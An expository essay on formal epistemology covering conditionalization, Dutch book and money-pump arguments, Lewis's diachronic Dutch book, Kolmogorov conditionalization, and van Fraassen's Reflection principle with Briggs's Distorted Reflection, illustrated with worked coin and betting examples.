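# How rational agents can revise their own update rules without becoming exploitable or incoherent

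## Update rules, and what it means to revise one

An update rule is a function from an agent's present degrees of belief and a new piece of evidence to the agent's new degrees of belief. The best-known rule, conditionalization, has its roots in a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and much of Bayesian epistemology asks whether a rational agent has to follow it. It is less settled how an agent may revise the rule itself. People do conclude that they have been learning badly, for instance because they started from a silly assumption or never considered the hypothesis that turned out to be true. An agent that acts on such a conclusion changes how it will respond to evidence from then on. Some of these changes expose the agent to a guaranteed loss, and others are hard to justify by the rule the agent wants to give up.

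### Credences, priors and rules

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before it receives some piece of evidence. Suppose a stranger is about to toss a coin once. The coin is either fair or two-headed, and an observer with no idea which it is has a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. The observer then has a credence of 1/2 that the coin is two-headed and lands heads, 1/4 that it is fair and lands heads, and 1/4 that it is fair and lands tails.

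The conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E. Heads has probability 3/4 here, and "two-headed and heads" has probability 1/2, so the conditional probability of a two-headed coin given heads is 2/3. An observer who follows conditionalization, and who learns only that the coin landed heads, adopts 2/3 as her new credence that it is two-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. She first sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor (4/3 in this case) so that they sum to 1. The two remaining possibilities keep their ratio of 2 to 1. This makes the rule intuitively appealing, because heads occurs in both possibilities and so gives no reason to favour either. A second head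 would raise the credence to 4/5, and a single tail would reduce it to 0.

Other rules are possible. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, defines an update rule as any function from a probability distribution and a piece of evidence to a probability distribution. This includes a function that always returns the prior unchanged. It also includes a "halfway rule" that moves each credence halfway from its old value to the conditional probability, which gives the two-headed hypothesis a credence of 7/12 after heads and 1/4 after tails. Someone who distrusts her own eyesight might prefer the halfway rule, because conditionalization gives evidence credence 1 and, as Weisberg points out, never lowers it. An observer who conditionalizes and misreads one toss as tails will hold the two-headed hypothesis at 0 however many heads follow.

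### Bets, pumps and scores

A bet on H with stake S pays S if H is true and nothing otherwise. For an agent with credence q in H, the fair price is qS, because at that price the agent's expected gain is zero by its own credences. For our observer, the fair price of a $1 bet that the coin is two-headed is 50 cents before the toss and about 67 cents after it lands heads.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at its own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $105 to receive $100. The loss is guaranteed because the two credences sum to 1.05 instead of 1. The general theorem is that credences that break the axioms of probability (no negative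 values, certainty for tautologies, and additivity for propositions that exclude each other) always admit a Dutch book. Credences that obey the axioms never admit one made of finitely many bets, because each fair bet has an expected value of zero, so the whole set does too, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. A diachronic Dutch book is one in which a bookmaker places the bets at different times, following a strategy fixed in advance.

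The argument is weak as a warning about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and that the agent would be sure to win if someone reversed the bets. The better reading goes back to Frank Ramsey, who observed in 1926 that the choices of a person with such credences would depend on how the options were presented. The agent with the two tickets prices a guaranteed $100 at $105 because it comes in two pieces. That is a defect in the agent's evaluations even if there is no bookmaker.

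This reading has problems too. It assumes that the agent values bets by their expected payoff and that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values. Someone who needs her last two dollars for the bus fare home will reasonably violate the second assumption. Also, a person who gives credence 1/2 to a mathematical claim that is in fact a theorem is open to a sure loss, but the bookmaker has to know the claim is a theorem to inflict it, and 1/2 may be the sensible response to everything that person knows. The encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books reports Richard Pettigrew's remedy, which is to count only losses that occur in every situation possible as far as the agent can tell. Others hold that the agent is inconsistent regardless of who is in a position to notice.

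The corresponding device for preferences is the money pump, a series of trades in which the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a new professor in 1955 and a corrupt dean with three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, each time for more prestige at slightly less pay, but she prefers C to A because the pay gap between them is large. Starting with A, she pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She then has the same contract as before and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

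Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up beforehand, since losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrationality. If the professor knows that there will be only three offers, she can reason backward from the last. She sees that accepting B would lead her to buy back A, which she likes less than C, so she pays for C and stops. Foresight does not protect her from every scheme, though. Suppose the dean first offers to leave her with A for good in exchange for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer B, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. If she turns down everything, she keeps A for free. At the last step she would take C over A. Knowing this, she would take B over C at the middle step. Her choice at the first step is therefore between B and A with the fee paid, and she pays the fee. That choice is reasonable given her preferences, so Gustafsson blames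 the preferences.

Some philosophers want a standard that has to do with truth and leaves money out of it. A scoring rule measures the inaccuracy of a credence by a penalty that grows with its distance from the truth value (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). The Brier score, for example, is the square of that distance. An observer who has seen one head and has credence 2/3 in the two-headed coin can work out the penalty she expects:

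2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 2/9, or about 0.222.

With the same credence, she expects a penalty of 0.229 for the halfway rule's 7/12 and 0.25 for staying at 1/2, and no number has a lower expected penalty than 2/3. A scoring rule is strictly proper when every probability function expects itself to be less inaccurate than any other. Unsquared distance is not strictly proper, because an observer with credence 2/3 would expect the lowest penalty from reporting a credence of 1.

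### Four ways of changing one's mind

When our observer sees heads and moves from 1/2 to 2/3, she applies her update rule without changing it. If she resolves to move only halfway from now on, she replaces the rule. She might instead keep conditionalization but decide that 1/2 was too high a starting point, because two-headed coins are rare, and replace that prior with 1/100. One head would then bring her to about 0.02 instead of 2/3. An agent can also keep its credences and preferences but replace its decision procedure, as the professor does if she stops judging each trade in isolation and starts to reason backward from the last one. In this report, "rule revision" means replacing an update rule, a prior or a decision procedure.

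A single new credence often does not show which of these has happened. An observer who reports 7/12 after heads may have started at 1/2 and used the halfway rule, or she may have started at 7/17 and conditionalized. After tails, she would have been at 1/4 in the first case and at 0 in the second. Arguments about revision therefore have to consider what an agent is disposed to do across all the evidence it might get, including evidence that never arrives.

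The distinction between following a rule and replacing the prior is also less sharp than the coin example makes it look. Weisberg notes that writers use "conditionalization" in two senses. In the first, the agent updates from the credences it actually has when the evidence comes in. In the second, it updates from the credences it ought to have had, given its earlier evidence. An observer who replaces a careless credence of 1/2 with 1/100 breaks the rule in the first sense but may be following it in the second. The second sense requires a standard for reasonable priors, and Bayesians disagree about whether there is one. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

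### Plans, surprises and the passage of time

Some revisions are planned. The observer may decide today to move to 7/12 if the coin lands heads, and anyone who knows her plan can tell today what her price will be if it does. Other revisions are unforeseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student who hears of general relativity for the first time and learns that it explains an old anomaly in Mercury's orbit. She forms a credence in the new theory and lowers her credence in Newton's. She had no plan for this revision and could hardly have made one, because she hadn't known the theory existed.

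The distinction affects how much the standard arguments prove. A norm on acts requires an agent's credences to actually change by conditionalization. The corresponding norm on plans requires only that any plan the agent has for learning E be a plan to conditionalize on E. According to the same entry, the main arguments for conditionalization, from sure loss and from accuracy, support the norm on plans. They don't count against the student, and they don't settle whether an agent that had a good plan yesterday must carry it out today.

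Coherence at a time differs from coherence over time. An observer whose credence that the coin is two-headed is 1/2 on Monday and 9/10 on Tuesday, with no toss in between, may satisfy the probability axioms on both days. Any fault would lie in how the two credences relate. Defenders of the time-slice view, including Brian Hedden, deny that there is any basic requirement on that relation. They hold that what an agent should believe on Tuesday depends on the evidence it has on Tuesday, not on its Monday credences, so the agent has no obligation to keep following its old rule. But a plan for the future is a present attitude, so it can conflict with the agent's other present attitudes, and a time-slice theorist can object to it on that ground.

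### The difficulty

A coherent agent can have a very bad prior. After a hundred black ravens and no exceptions, it can satisfy every probability axiom, conditionalize correctly, and become less confident that the next raven will be black. An onlooker would want the agent to start again from a different prior, but the agent has no reason to. By its own conditional credences, a raven of another colour has become more likely, and by any strictly proper scoring rule it expects those credences to be more accurate than the onlooker's. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, agents who conditionalize will converge on the truth with probability 1, but that probability is the agent's own. Each distribution, as Weisberg puts it, "sees itself as sure to converge to the truth", so the theorems don't guarantee that more evidence will correct a bad prior.

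If the agent plans to change anyway, others who know of the plan can bet on it. Suppose the observer has credence 1/2 today that the coin is two-headed, and knows that tomorrow, with no toss in between, she will adopt a prior of 2/5. A bookmaker who knows only what she knows sells her a ticket today for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin is two-headed, then buys it back tomorrow for 40. He gains 10 cents whichever coin it is. Plans that depend on the evidence, like the halfway rule, lose to a more elaborate strategy that David Lewis devised. The bets show that her plan is odd, because she could adopt 2/5 now if she has good reason to think it is the better number, and if she has none, it is unclear why she intends to adopt it tomorrow.

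An agent can try to avoid the problem by building its doubts into the prior. The observer who worries about her eyesight can give some credence to the hypothesis that she misreads one toss in ten, and treat what she learns as "the toss looked like tails" instead of "the toss was tails". She can then correct an early mistake by conditionalizing on how later tosses look, without exposing herself to a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. But she is still using the same update rule, applied to a larger set of hypotheses. This approach doesn't cover cases where the reason to change the rule is something the agent's prior gives zero probability, or something the agent hadn't thought of when it settled on that prior.

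## The Dutch book against a planned departure from Bayes' rule

A bookmaker cannot beat the halfway rule just by selling a ticket today and buying it back tomorrow. An observer who follows the rule expects to be at 7/12 with probability 3/4 and at 1/4 with probability 1/4. These average to her current 1/2, so a trade that costs her money after tails makes her money after heads. David Lewis's strategy avoids this problem by using a bet that counts only if the coin lands a particular way. He wrote the argument as a course handout in 1972, and Paul Teller published it, with acknowledgement, in 1973. Lewis eventually printed the handout itself in *Why conditionalize?* (1999).

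### How the agent loses ten cents

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E and conditional credence 0.6 in H given E, and plans to raise its credence in H to 0.8 if it learns E. The bookmaker first buys a conditional bet from the agent for 60 cents. If E is true, the bet pays $1 if H is true and nothing if H is false. If E is false, the bet is void and the agent refunds the 60 cents.

That price follows from the agent's ordinary credences, so Lewis needed no special assumption about conditional bets. The bookmaker can build the same bet from two tickets, one that pays $1 if H and E are both true and one that pays 60 cents if E is false. The agent has credence 0.3 that H and E are both true and 0.5 that E is false, so it charges 30 cents for each ticket. If E is false, the bookmaker gets his 60 cents back. If E is true, he has paid 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true.

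The bookie then waits to learn whether E is true. If E is false, he does nothing. If E is true, the agent's credence in H is now 0.8, and he sells the ticket back for 80 cents, so the agent has paid 80 cents to get out of a bet it took on for 60. Lewis's version ends there, so the agent can lose but cannot gain. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, adds a side bet that makes the agent lose whether or not E is true. At the outset, the agent also pays 10 cents for a ticket that returns 20 cents if E is true, which is a fair price at a credence of 0.5 in E.

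| Outcome | Conditional bet sold at 0.60 | Bet on H bought at 0.80 | Side bet | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E and H true | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| E true, H false | +0.60 | −0.80 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| E false | 0 | no bet | −0.10 | −0.10 |

For the general case, let c be the conditional credence in H given E, q the credence the agent plans to have after E, and d the gap between them. The two bets on H cost the agent d if E is true and nothing if it is false. The side bet returns d if E is true, and its fair price is P(E) × d. So if E is true, the agent loses d, gets d back and is out the price of the side bet, and if E is false, it is out only that price. For each dollar staked on H,

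sure loss = P(E) × |q − c|.

If q is lower than c, the bookmaker sells first and buys later, and the formula is the same. For the halfway rule after heads, P(E) is 3/4 and the gap between 2/3 and 7/12 is 1/12, so the observer loses 1/16 of a dollar, or about 6 cents, whichever way the coin lands. By the same formula, an observer who departs from Bayes' rule only after rare evidence loses very little.

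Lewis, who like Ramsey was not worried about actual bookmakers, took the loss as a sign that the agent has contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction. Here the transaction is acquiring a $1 bet on H if and only if E occurs. The agent's present prices for the two tickets imply a value of 60 cents, but its plan implies 80 cents.

### Why conditionalizing is safe

Skyrms showed in 1987 that a bookmaker can't do this to an agent that satisfies the probability axioms and conditionalizes. If every rule were exploitable in this way, the argument would prove little. As Skyrms summarises the proof, betting tomorrow gives the bookmaker nothing he couldn't get by betting today. If the agent's credence in H after E will be 0.6, then a bet on H at 60 cents, placed tomorrow if E occurs, has the same payoff in every case as a bet on H conditional on E, placed now at 60 cents. Any strategy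 spread over both days is therefore equivalent to a set of bets at today's prices, and coherent prices don't allow a Dutch book.

Both results assumed that every possible piece of evidence has a positive prior probability. Scientists often violate this assumption because they condition on the exact values of continuous quantities. A navigator who learns her exact distance from a lighthouse has learned something she gave probability 0, and the usual definition of conditional probability then divides zero by zero. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* instead uses Andrey Kolmogorov's definition. It requires a function that assigns a credence in H to each possible distance. Integrating this function over any range of distances, weighted by the prior, must give the prior probability that H is true and the distance lies in that range.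 Rescorla proves that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its plan departs from every such function, and is safe if its plan matches one.

The bookmaker now profits only if the planned departure covers a range of values with positive total probability. If the navigator plans to be 0.2 too confident at every distance below a mile, and gives probability 0.5 to being that close, she loses 10 cents on the dollar as before. She loses nothing if she plans to be 0.2 too confident at exactly one distance, because Kolmogorov's condition doesn't constrain her credences on a set of outcomes with total probability 0. In this theory, credences conditional on a probability-zero proposition can also depend on which alternatives one might have learned instead. For example, given that a random point on the globe lies on a particular great circle, the right credences about where it lies can depend on whether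 one treats the circle as the equator or as a pair of meridians.

The strategy can also fail if the agent and the bookmaker misread their evidence. Suppose that, in the ten-cent example, both become certain of E because they misread an instrument, and E is in fact false. The conditional bet is void, and the agent has lost 10 cents on the side bet. But it has also paid 80 cents for a ticket on H. If H is true, it makes 20 cents on that ticket and ends up 10 cents ahead, so the loss is no longer sure. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, repairs the strategy by making the later bet conditional as well. Whatever the two have become certain of, the bookmaker offers to sell a conditional bet on H given E for 80 cents. An agent that is certain of E considers this fair, and an agent that is certain E is false has no objection, because it expects the bet to be void. Both conditional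 bets now take effect if E is true and are void if E is false, so the agent loses 10 cents even if its new certainty is mistaken.

In *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla (2023) proves both theorems for evidence that may be false and may have prior probability 0. He also lists the rule's remaining difficulties. For some badly behaved probability spaces, no function of the required kind exists, and where one exists there are usually infinitely many. In some cases, Kolmogorov's conditions even allow an agent to learn exactly which point between 0 and 1 is the true one and keep its uniform prior unchanged. These cases rarely come up in scientific practice, but they show that a response to evidence can be immune to sure loss without being sensible.

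Some experiences don't make an agent certain of anything. An observer who glimpses the coin in bad light may become 90% confident that it landed heads. Under Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditionalization, she averages her old credences conditional on heads and on tails, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Skyrms extended the betting argument to this rule by supposing that the agent later learns for certain how the coin landed. Lewis did not object to Jeffrey's rule, but he addressed his own advice to a "severely idealized, superhuman subject" who never mistakes the evidence, and for whom hedging against mistakes is a waste.

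### What the bookmaker has to know

The bookmaker needs to know, before E occurs, whether the agent's later credence will be above or below 0.6, because this determines whether he should start by buying or by selling. For the side bet, he also needs some idea of the size of the gap. It is legitimate to assume he knows this because the argument is aimed at an agent who has a rule and knows what it is, and the bookmaker gets no information that the agent lacks.

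D. Kaplan, a Princeton student, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out to Lewis that the strategy fails if the agent doesn't know its own rule. Suppose the agent will jump to either 0.8 or 0.4 after E, without knowing which. A bookmaker who buys the conditional bet for 60 cents, hoping to sell it back for 80, may find the agent will pay only 40. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, notes that an agent disposed to pick its new credences at random is not open to a diachronic Dutch book. So the theorem singles out conditionalization among update rules, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has no rule. As Skyrms writes, the proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule".

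### What the agent might learn

Lewis also assumed that the agent knows in advance the list of things it might learn, and that exactly one item on the list is true. He had each item describe a course of experience in full detail, to explain why the agent should conditionalize on everything it has learned and nothing more. If the bookmaker learns a detail that the agent misses, he may be able to profit from it, but profit from better information doesn't count against the agent.

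Agents who conditionalize can also lose money if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. In Gallow's example, a participant in an experiment is about to enter a room containing an object. It is a cube or a sphere, and green or blue, but not a blue cube. If the room is lit, she will see the object's colour, and if it is dark, she will feel its shape. A truthful friend tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. If she gives credence 1/3 to each of the three possibilities (a green cube, a green sphere and a blue sphere), conditionalizing on either piece of evidence raises her credence in a green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can buy a $1 ticket on a green sphere from her for 33 cents before she learns this evidence and sell it back afterwards for 50 cents.

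In this story the participant would presumably notice whether the light was on. Her full evidence would then be "lit, and green" or "dark, and a sphere". These exclude each other, and conditionalizing on them is safe. Lewis's insistence on complete experiences is supposed to work this way. It is less clear that it works when perception is inexact and an agent can't always tell which of two similar experiences it is having, a possibility Timothy Williamson has argued for. Gallow concludes that either a foreseeable sure loss is sometimes compatible with rationality, or the rational response to a piece of evidence depends on what else one might have learned, and so isn't a function of the prior and the evidence alone.

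### Why not refuse the bets?

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that an agent that knows its own plan would foresee the loss, decline the opening bets and keep its money. Skyrms replies that declining doesn't help, because the bookmaker can still trade with the agent after E occurs. In the ten-cent example, the agent knows that if E occurs it will pay 80 cents for a ticket that it now considers worth only 60 cents in that event. Since E has probability 0.5, the agent's expected loss from declining the opening bets is 10 cents, the same amount it is certain to lose by accepting them. If the bookmaker pays the agent a tiny premium on every transaction, the agent will prefer the sure loss, because accepting involves more transactions and so more premiums.

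The bookmaker also has a reason to return, because if he started with the agent's credences and conditionalized, he expects to make 20 cents on the later sale whether or not the agent took the earlier bets. The agent could escape by resolving today never to bet at 0.8, but it would then be giving up its plan to let that credence guide its actions. Skyrms adds that an agent choosing an update rule before it meets such a bookmaker would expect to break even with conditionalization and to lose with any other rule, so by its own current credences the agent already has reason to conditionalize.

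### Two times and two people

David Christensen objected in 1991 that the same kind of argument would show that married couples have to agree about the weather. He imagines that his credence in rain is 25% and his wife's is 50%. A bookie offers him a bet that loses $3 if it rains and wins $1 if it doesn't, and offers her one that wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each bet is fair given the credence of the person who takes it, but together the couple lose $1 whether or not it rains. Nobody thinks that this makes either of them irrational or obliges them to agree. Christensen asks why a loss shared between Monday's self and Tuesday's self should be any different.

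A difference between an earlier and a later credence isn't enough to show irrationality, because ordinary learning also produces such differences. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley, 2024) describes an agent who is 50% confident on Sunday that Monday will be cloudy and 90% confident after looking at the sky on Monday. On Sunday the agent accepts a bet that loses £5 if it is cloudy and wins £5 if it isn't. On Monday the agent accepts another that wins £2 if it is cloudy and loses £9 if it isn't. Together the bets lose £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't. But nobody could have planned this pair of bets without knowing on Sunday which way the agent's credence would move, and an agent who knew that would already have changed the Sunday credence.

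Lewis's argument instead targets the agent's present plan for changing its credences. Skyrms defines coherence for a pair consisting of the agent's prices today and a function from possible observations to later prices, both of which the agent has today. When Christensen accepts his bet on the rain, he has no plan for his wife's credences and no way of choosing them. The agent that plans to move to 0.8 can choose a different plan, and judged by its present credences, its plan is a bad choice. Rescorla likewise faults the plan because, by the agent's own judgment, it risks a loss with no prospect of gain, whether or not anyone is around to exploit it.

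Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, concede more to Christensen. They hold that people, or stages of one person, are under pressure to be coherent when they share some value and can coordinate their actions in pursuit of it. A person's earlier and later stages usually meet both conditions, while strangers usually meet neither. But a couple with a joint account who could easily have talked before betting may have some reason to agree on a price for a bet on rain, and a person who cannot coordinate with their later stages has less reason to conform to them. This seems to explain fairly well why Christensen's example is convincing for most pairs of people and less so for business partners. It also makes coherence over time depend on circumstances, whereas Lewis thought it was required of any ideally rational agent.

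There is some disagreement about whether the loss is "sure" in the relevant sense. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) counts a set of bets as showing incoherence only if the agent would lose under every interpretation of the claims it bets on, by analogy with logical inconsistency. The standard books against violations of the probability axioms pass this test, but she leaves open whether any book against non-conditionalizers does. Rescorla rejects the test because people bet on propositions, not uninterpreted sentences.

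Skyrms's reply to Christensen is the most convincing of these, but it limits the argument to the plans an agent has today and leaves open whether the agent must carry them out. It also does not cover an agent who merely predicts that its credences will change, for instance because someone is going to drug it. The betting argument for van Fraassen's principle of Reflection concerns such predictions.

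### Planned changes of rule

The argument applies to an agent's plans to switch between update rules as well as to the rules themselves. Suppose the stranger will toss the coin three times, and the observer plans to conditionalize at first but switch to the halfway rule if the first two tosses both land heads. After two heads, her credence is 4/5. If the third toss is also heads, conditionalization would raise it to 8/9, but the halfway rule raises it only to the midpoint, 38/45. The probability of three heads is 9/16 and the gap is 2/45, so a bookmaker who knows her policy can make a sure 2.5 cents on the dollar.

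The switch needs no special treatment, because the agent's two rules and its instructions for switching together assign a credence to every possible sequence of tosses, which makes them an update rule in the sense that Lewis's proof requires. The same is true if the agent has a hundred rules, rules for choosing between the rules, or a plan to replace its prior if the evidence fits it badly. As long as the agent can say in advance what it would believe after each possible course of experience, it has a single update rule. It avoids the Dutch book only if that rule agrees with conditionalization on its original prior, except perhaps on evidence to which the prior gives a total probability of 0.

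Leaving the decision to chance doesn't help if the agent can see the outcome. Suppose that after E it will toss a fair coin, unrelated to H, and move to 0.8 on heads and 0.4 on tails. The result of the toss is then part of its evidence. Its present credence in H given E and heads is still 0.6, so the bookmaker makes the first bet conditional on both E and heads. These have a joint probability of 0.25, and the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.2, so the agent loses 5 cents. The agent that picks its credences "at random" is safe from this only because its choice doesn't depend on anything the two parties can bet on beforehand.

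Some plans that look like changes of rule are harmless. If the observer's prior includes doubts about her eyesight, a plan to stop trusting her eyes when they disagree with a camera may just be conditionalization. A plan that changed how she responds to evidence would have to set her credence, for some possible evidence, to something other than her prior credence conditional on that evidence, and she now considers that the wrong price for a bet.

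The agent can't avoid violating Bayes' rule by first adjusting its prior so that the later change counts as conditionalization, because the adjustment itself isn't an instance of conditionalization. Skyrms discusses this using the example of Ulysses, who foresees that hearing the Sirens will convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. Ulysses could make that later change comply with the rule by raising his present credence in a safe voyage, conditional on hearing the song, to 1, but this would be a disastrous way to become coherent. Skyrms agrees with Maher that coherence isn't worth having if the consequences are bad enough.

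### Unannounced changes

Suppose the agent planned to have a credence of 0.6 after learning E but, on learning E, jumps to 0.8 without having intended to. If the bookmaker already holds a ticket he bought from the agent for 60 cents, he can sell it back at a profit. But he had no strategy that guaranteed this profit, since he wouldn't have made it if the agent had jumped to 0.4. The Dutch book therefore doesn't show what, if anything, is wrong with the unplanned change.

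An agent that has a plan but keeps it secret avoids exploitation only because the bookmaker lacks information that the agent has. On Lewis's reading of the argument, the fault is the pair of conflicting valuations, which the agent still has even if nobody else knows about them.

Lewis granted Kaplan and Harman that an agent that really has no plan can't be exploited without superior knowledge, but replied that being unable to tell in advance how a course of experience would change one's beliefs is "a different kind" of irrationality. He gave no argument for this in the handout, and no set of bets supports it. It is plausible for his superhuman subject, who has already thought of every hypothesis and who, as Lewis wrote of conceptual discoveries in his 1997 introduction, "made them all in his cradle". For everyone else, Lewis thought that some departures from the ideal compensate for others.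 For example, he thought that a person who divides her credence between three hypotheses and "none of the above", and then notices a fourth that is far better than the others, would be wise to move some credence to it, although this isn't conditionalizing on any experience.

So an unforeseen change may be an improvement, but escaping the Dutch book is no evidence that it is. Suppose two agents planned to have credence 0.6 in H after learning E, but both move to 0.8 instead, one because it found an arithmetical mistake in how it arrived at 0.6, and the other because it took a liking to H. The bookmaker has no strategy against either, and he won't get one later if both are coherent again after the jump and conditionalize from then on. Anyone who thinks only the first agent was entitled to the change needs a standard based on the reasons for it.

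## Trusting future beliefs when no rule fixes them

An agent can expect its credences to change without having planned the change. Someone going to a party may expect drink to make her overconfident by midnight. A mathematician may expect another week's thought to change her confidence in a conjecture, but have no rule that determines whether it will rise or fall. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to these cases because its bookmaker exploits the agent's plan for updating. Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984 argued for a principle that also covers changes the agent foresees but hasn't planned. Van Fraassen called it Reflection, and the rough idea is that an agent should treat its future self as an expert.

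### The formula

Write C₀ for an agent's present credences and C₁ for its credences at some later time. Van Fraassen's principle is

C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r.

On the supposition that it will later have credence r in A, the agent now has credence r in A. The principle applies to every value r that the agent gives some positive chance of reaching. Since an agent usually doesn't know which value it will reach, it has to average over them:

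C₀(A) = Σ C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) × C₀(C₁(A) = r) = Σ r × C₀(C₁(A) = r).

The first equality holds for any coherent agent, and the second follows from Reflection. The last expression is the agent's expected future credence, so under Reflection, present credence equals expected future credence. If this holds at every stage, the agent's credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given present information, equals its present value.

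The coin observer satisfies this condition as long as she conditionalizes. Before the first toss, her credence in the two-headed coin is 1/2, which equals her expected credence after the toss, 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0. After one head, her credence is 2/3. She then gives probability 5/6 to another head, which would raise her credence to 4/5, and a tail would lower it to 0, so her expected credence is 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3. Each toss can change her credence, but she never expects it to rise or fall on average.

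The averaged equation is weaker than van Fraassen's formula. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in rain and knows that it will move to 0.9 or 0.1 depending on a fair coin toss unrelated to the weather. The average is still 1/2, so the averaged equation holds. But the agent's present credence in rain, on the supposition that it ends up at 0.9, is also 1/2, and the formula requires 0.9. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) separates the two versions and identifies the conditional one with the martingale property. In effect, the truth value of A (1 or 0) becomes the last term in the sequence of credences, and each earlier credence has to be the right estimate of it.

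### The Dutch book, and why people resist it

Van Fraassen's Dutch book has the same form as Lewis's, with "my later credence in A is r" in place of the evidence. Suppose our party guest has a darts match at midnight. She thinks there is a 50% chance that by then she will have drunk enough to be 0.9 confident of winning. Her present credence that she will win, given that she will be that confident, is 0.3. The bookmaker pays her 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if she wins and is void unless her midnight credence is 0.9. If it is 0.9, he sells the bet back to her for 90 cents, and she has lost 60 cents. He also sells her, for 30 cents, a ticket that returns 60 cents if her midnight credence is 0.9. She ends up 30 cents down whether or not she drinks. The bookmaker needs to know her present credences, including those about her own later confidence, and to see her price at midnight, but he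 doesn't need to know in advance whether she will drink.

The guest could avoid the loss by obeying Reflection, but she would have to raise her conditional credence from 0.3 to 0.9. She would then be treating her drunken confidence as excellent evidence about her dart throwing, which hardly anyone thinks she should do.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample to Reflection. In David Christensen's example, someone is certain she will take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires her to be 99% confident now. In William Talbott's, a diner eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget tonight's meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires her to lower her credence that she is having spaghetti tonight to 10%, even while the plate is in front of her.

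An agent can have reason to distrust her future beliefs even if her faculties don't fail. In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. She is now on the mountain path and knows it. She also knows that on arrival, with her memories intact, she will have a credence of only 1/2 that she came this way, because she would remember mountains in either case.

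Briggs defends Reflection in one of the six cases, which comes from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks that if the scientist really expects to doubt her hypothesis because of true evidence that she will weigh correctly, she should be doubtful now, before the contrary evidence arrives.

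The scientist differs from the others in what she expects to cause the change. Briggs proves that Reflection follows from the probability axioms if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and that the evidence it conditionalizes on will be true. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its own credences, that its possible pieces of evidence exclude each other and cover every case, and that it is certain conditionalization is the right way to update. For agents who don't meet the conditions, Briggs offers a corrected formula called Distorted Reflection:

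C₀(A | C₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to overshoot. To calculate it, take each body of evidence the agent might have when it ends up at r, subtract from r the agent's present credence in A given that evidence and that outcome, and average the differences, weighted by their probabilities. For the darts player, D is 0.6. D is smaller in Patrick Maher's example of a magician. You are 90% sure that he knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will completely believe whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing and right, and a 5% chance that he is guessing and wrong. So D is 0.05, and if you suppose that he will convince you of heads, your present credence in heads should be 0.95.

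Briggs points out that Distorted Reflection is a theorem, so no coherent agent can violate it. Like Bayes' theorem, it is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge. The agent still has to judge how much a drink or a magician distorts its beliefs. D can also be close to 0 for an agent with poor judgment, if the agent thinks it is as likely to overrate its evidence as to underrate it. Briggs regards agreement with Reflection in that case as a lucky coincidence.

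### Incoherence or self-doubt?

If the guest is right to violate Reflection, the Dutch book against her must be flawed, and perhaps Lewis's is too. Briggs tries to save Lewis's argument by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. A person who believes that she has contradictory beliefs about the rain is only doubting herself. She must be wrong about something, since either she has no such beliefs or one of them is false. But her belief about herself could be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

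Briggs's "suppositional test" applies this distinction to bets. It holds fixed the bets the agent actually accepts and works out what they would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where the agent's credences are different. If the bets lose money in every world, the agent is incoherent. If they lose money only in worlds where the agent has the credences that led it to accept them, the Dutch book reveals self-doubt.

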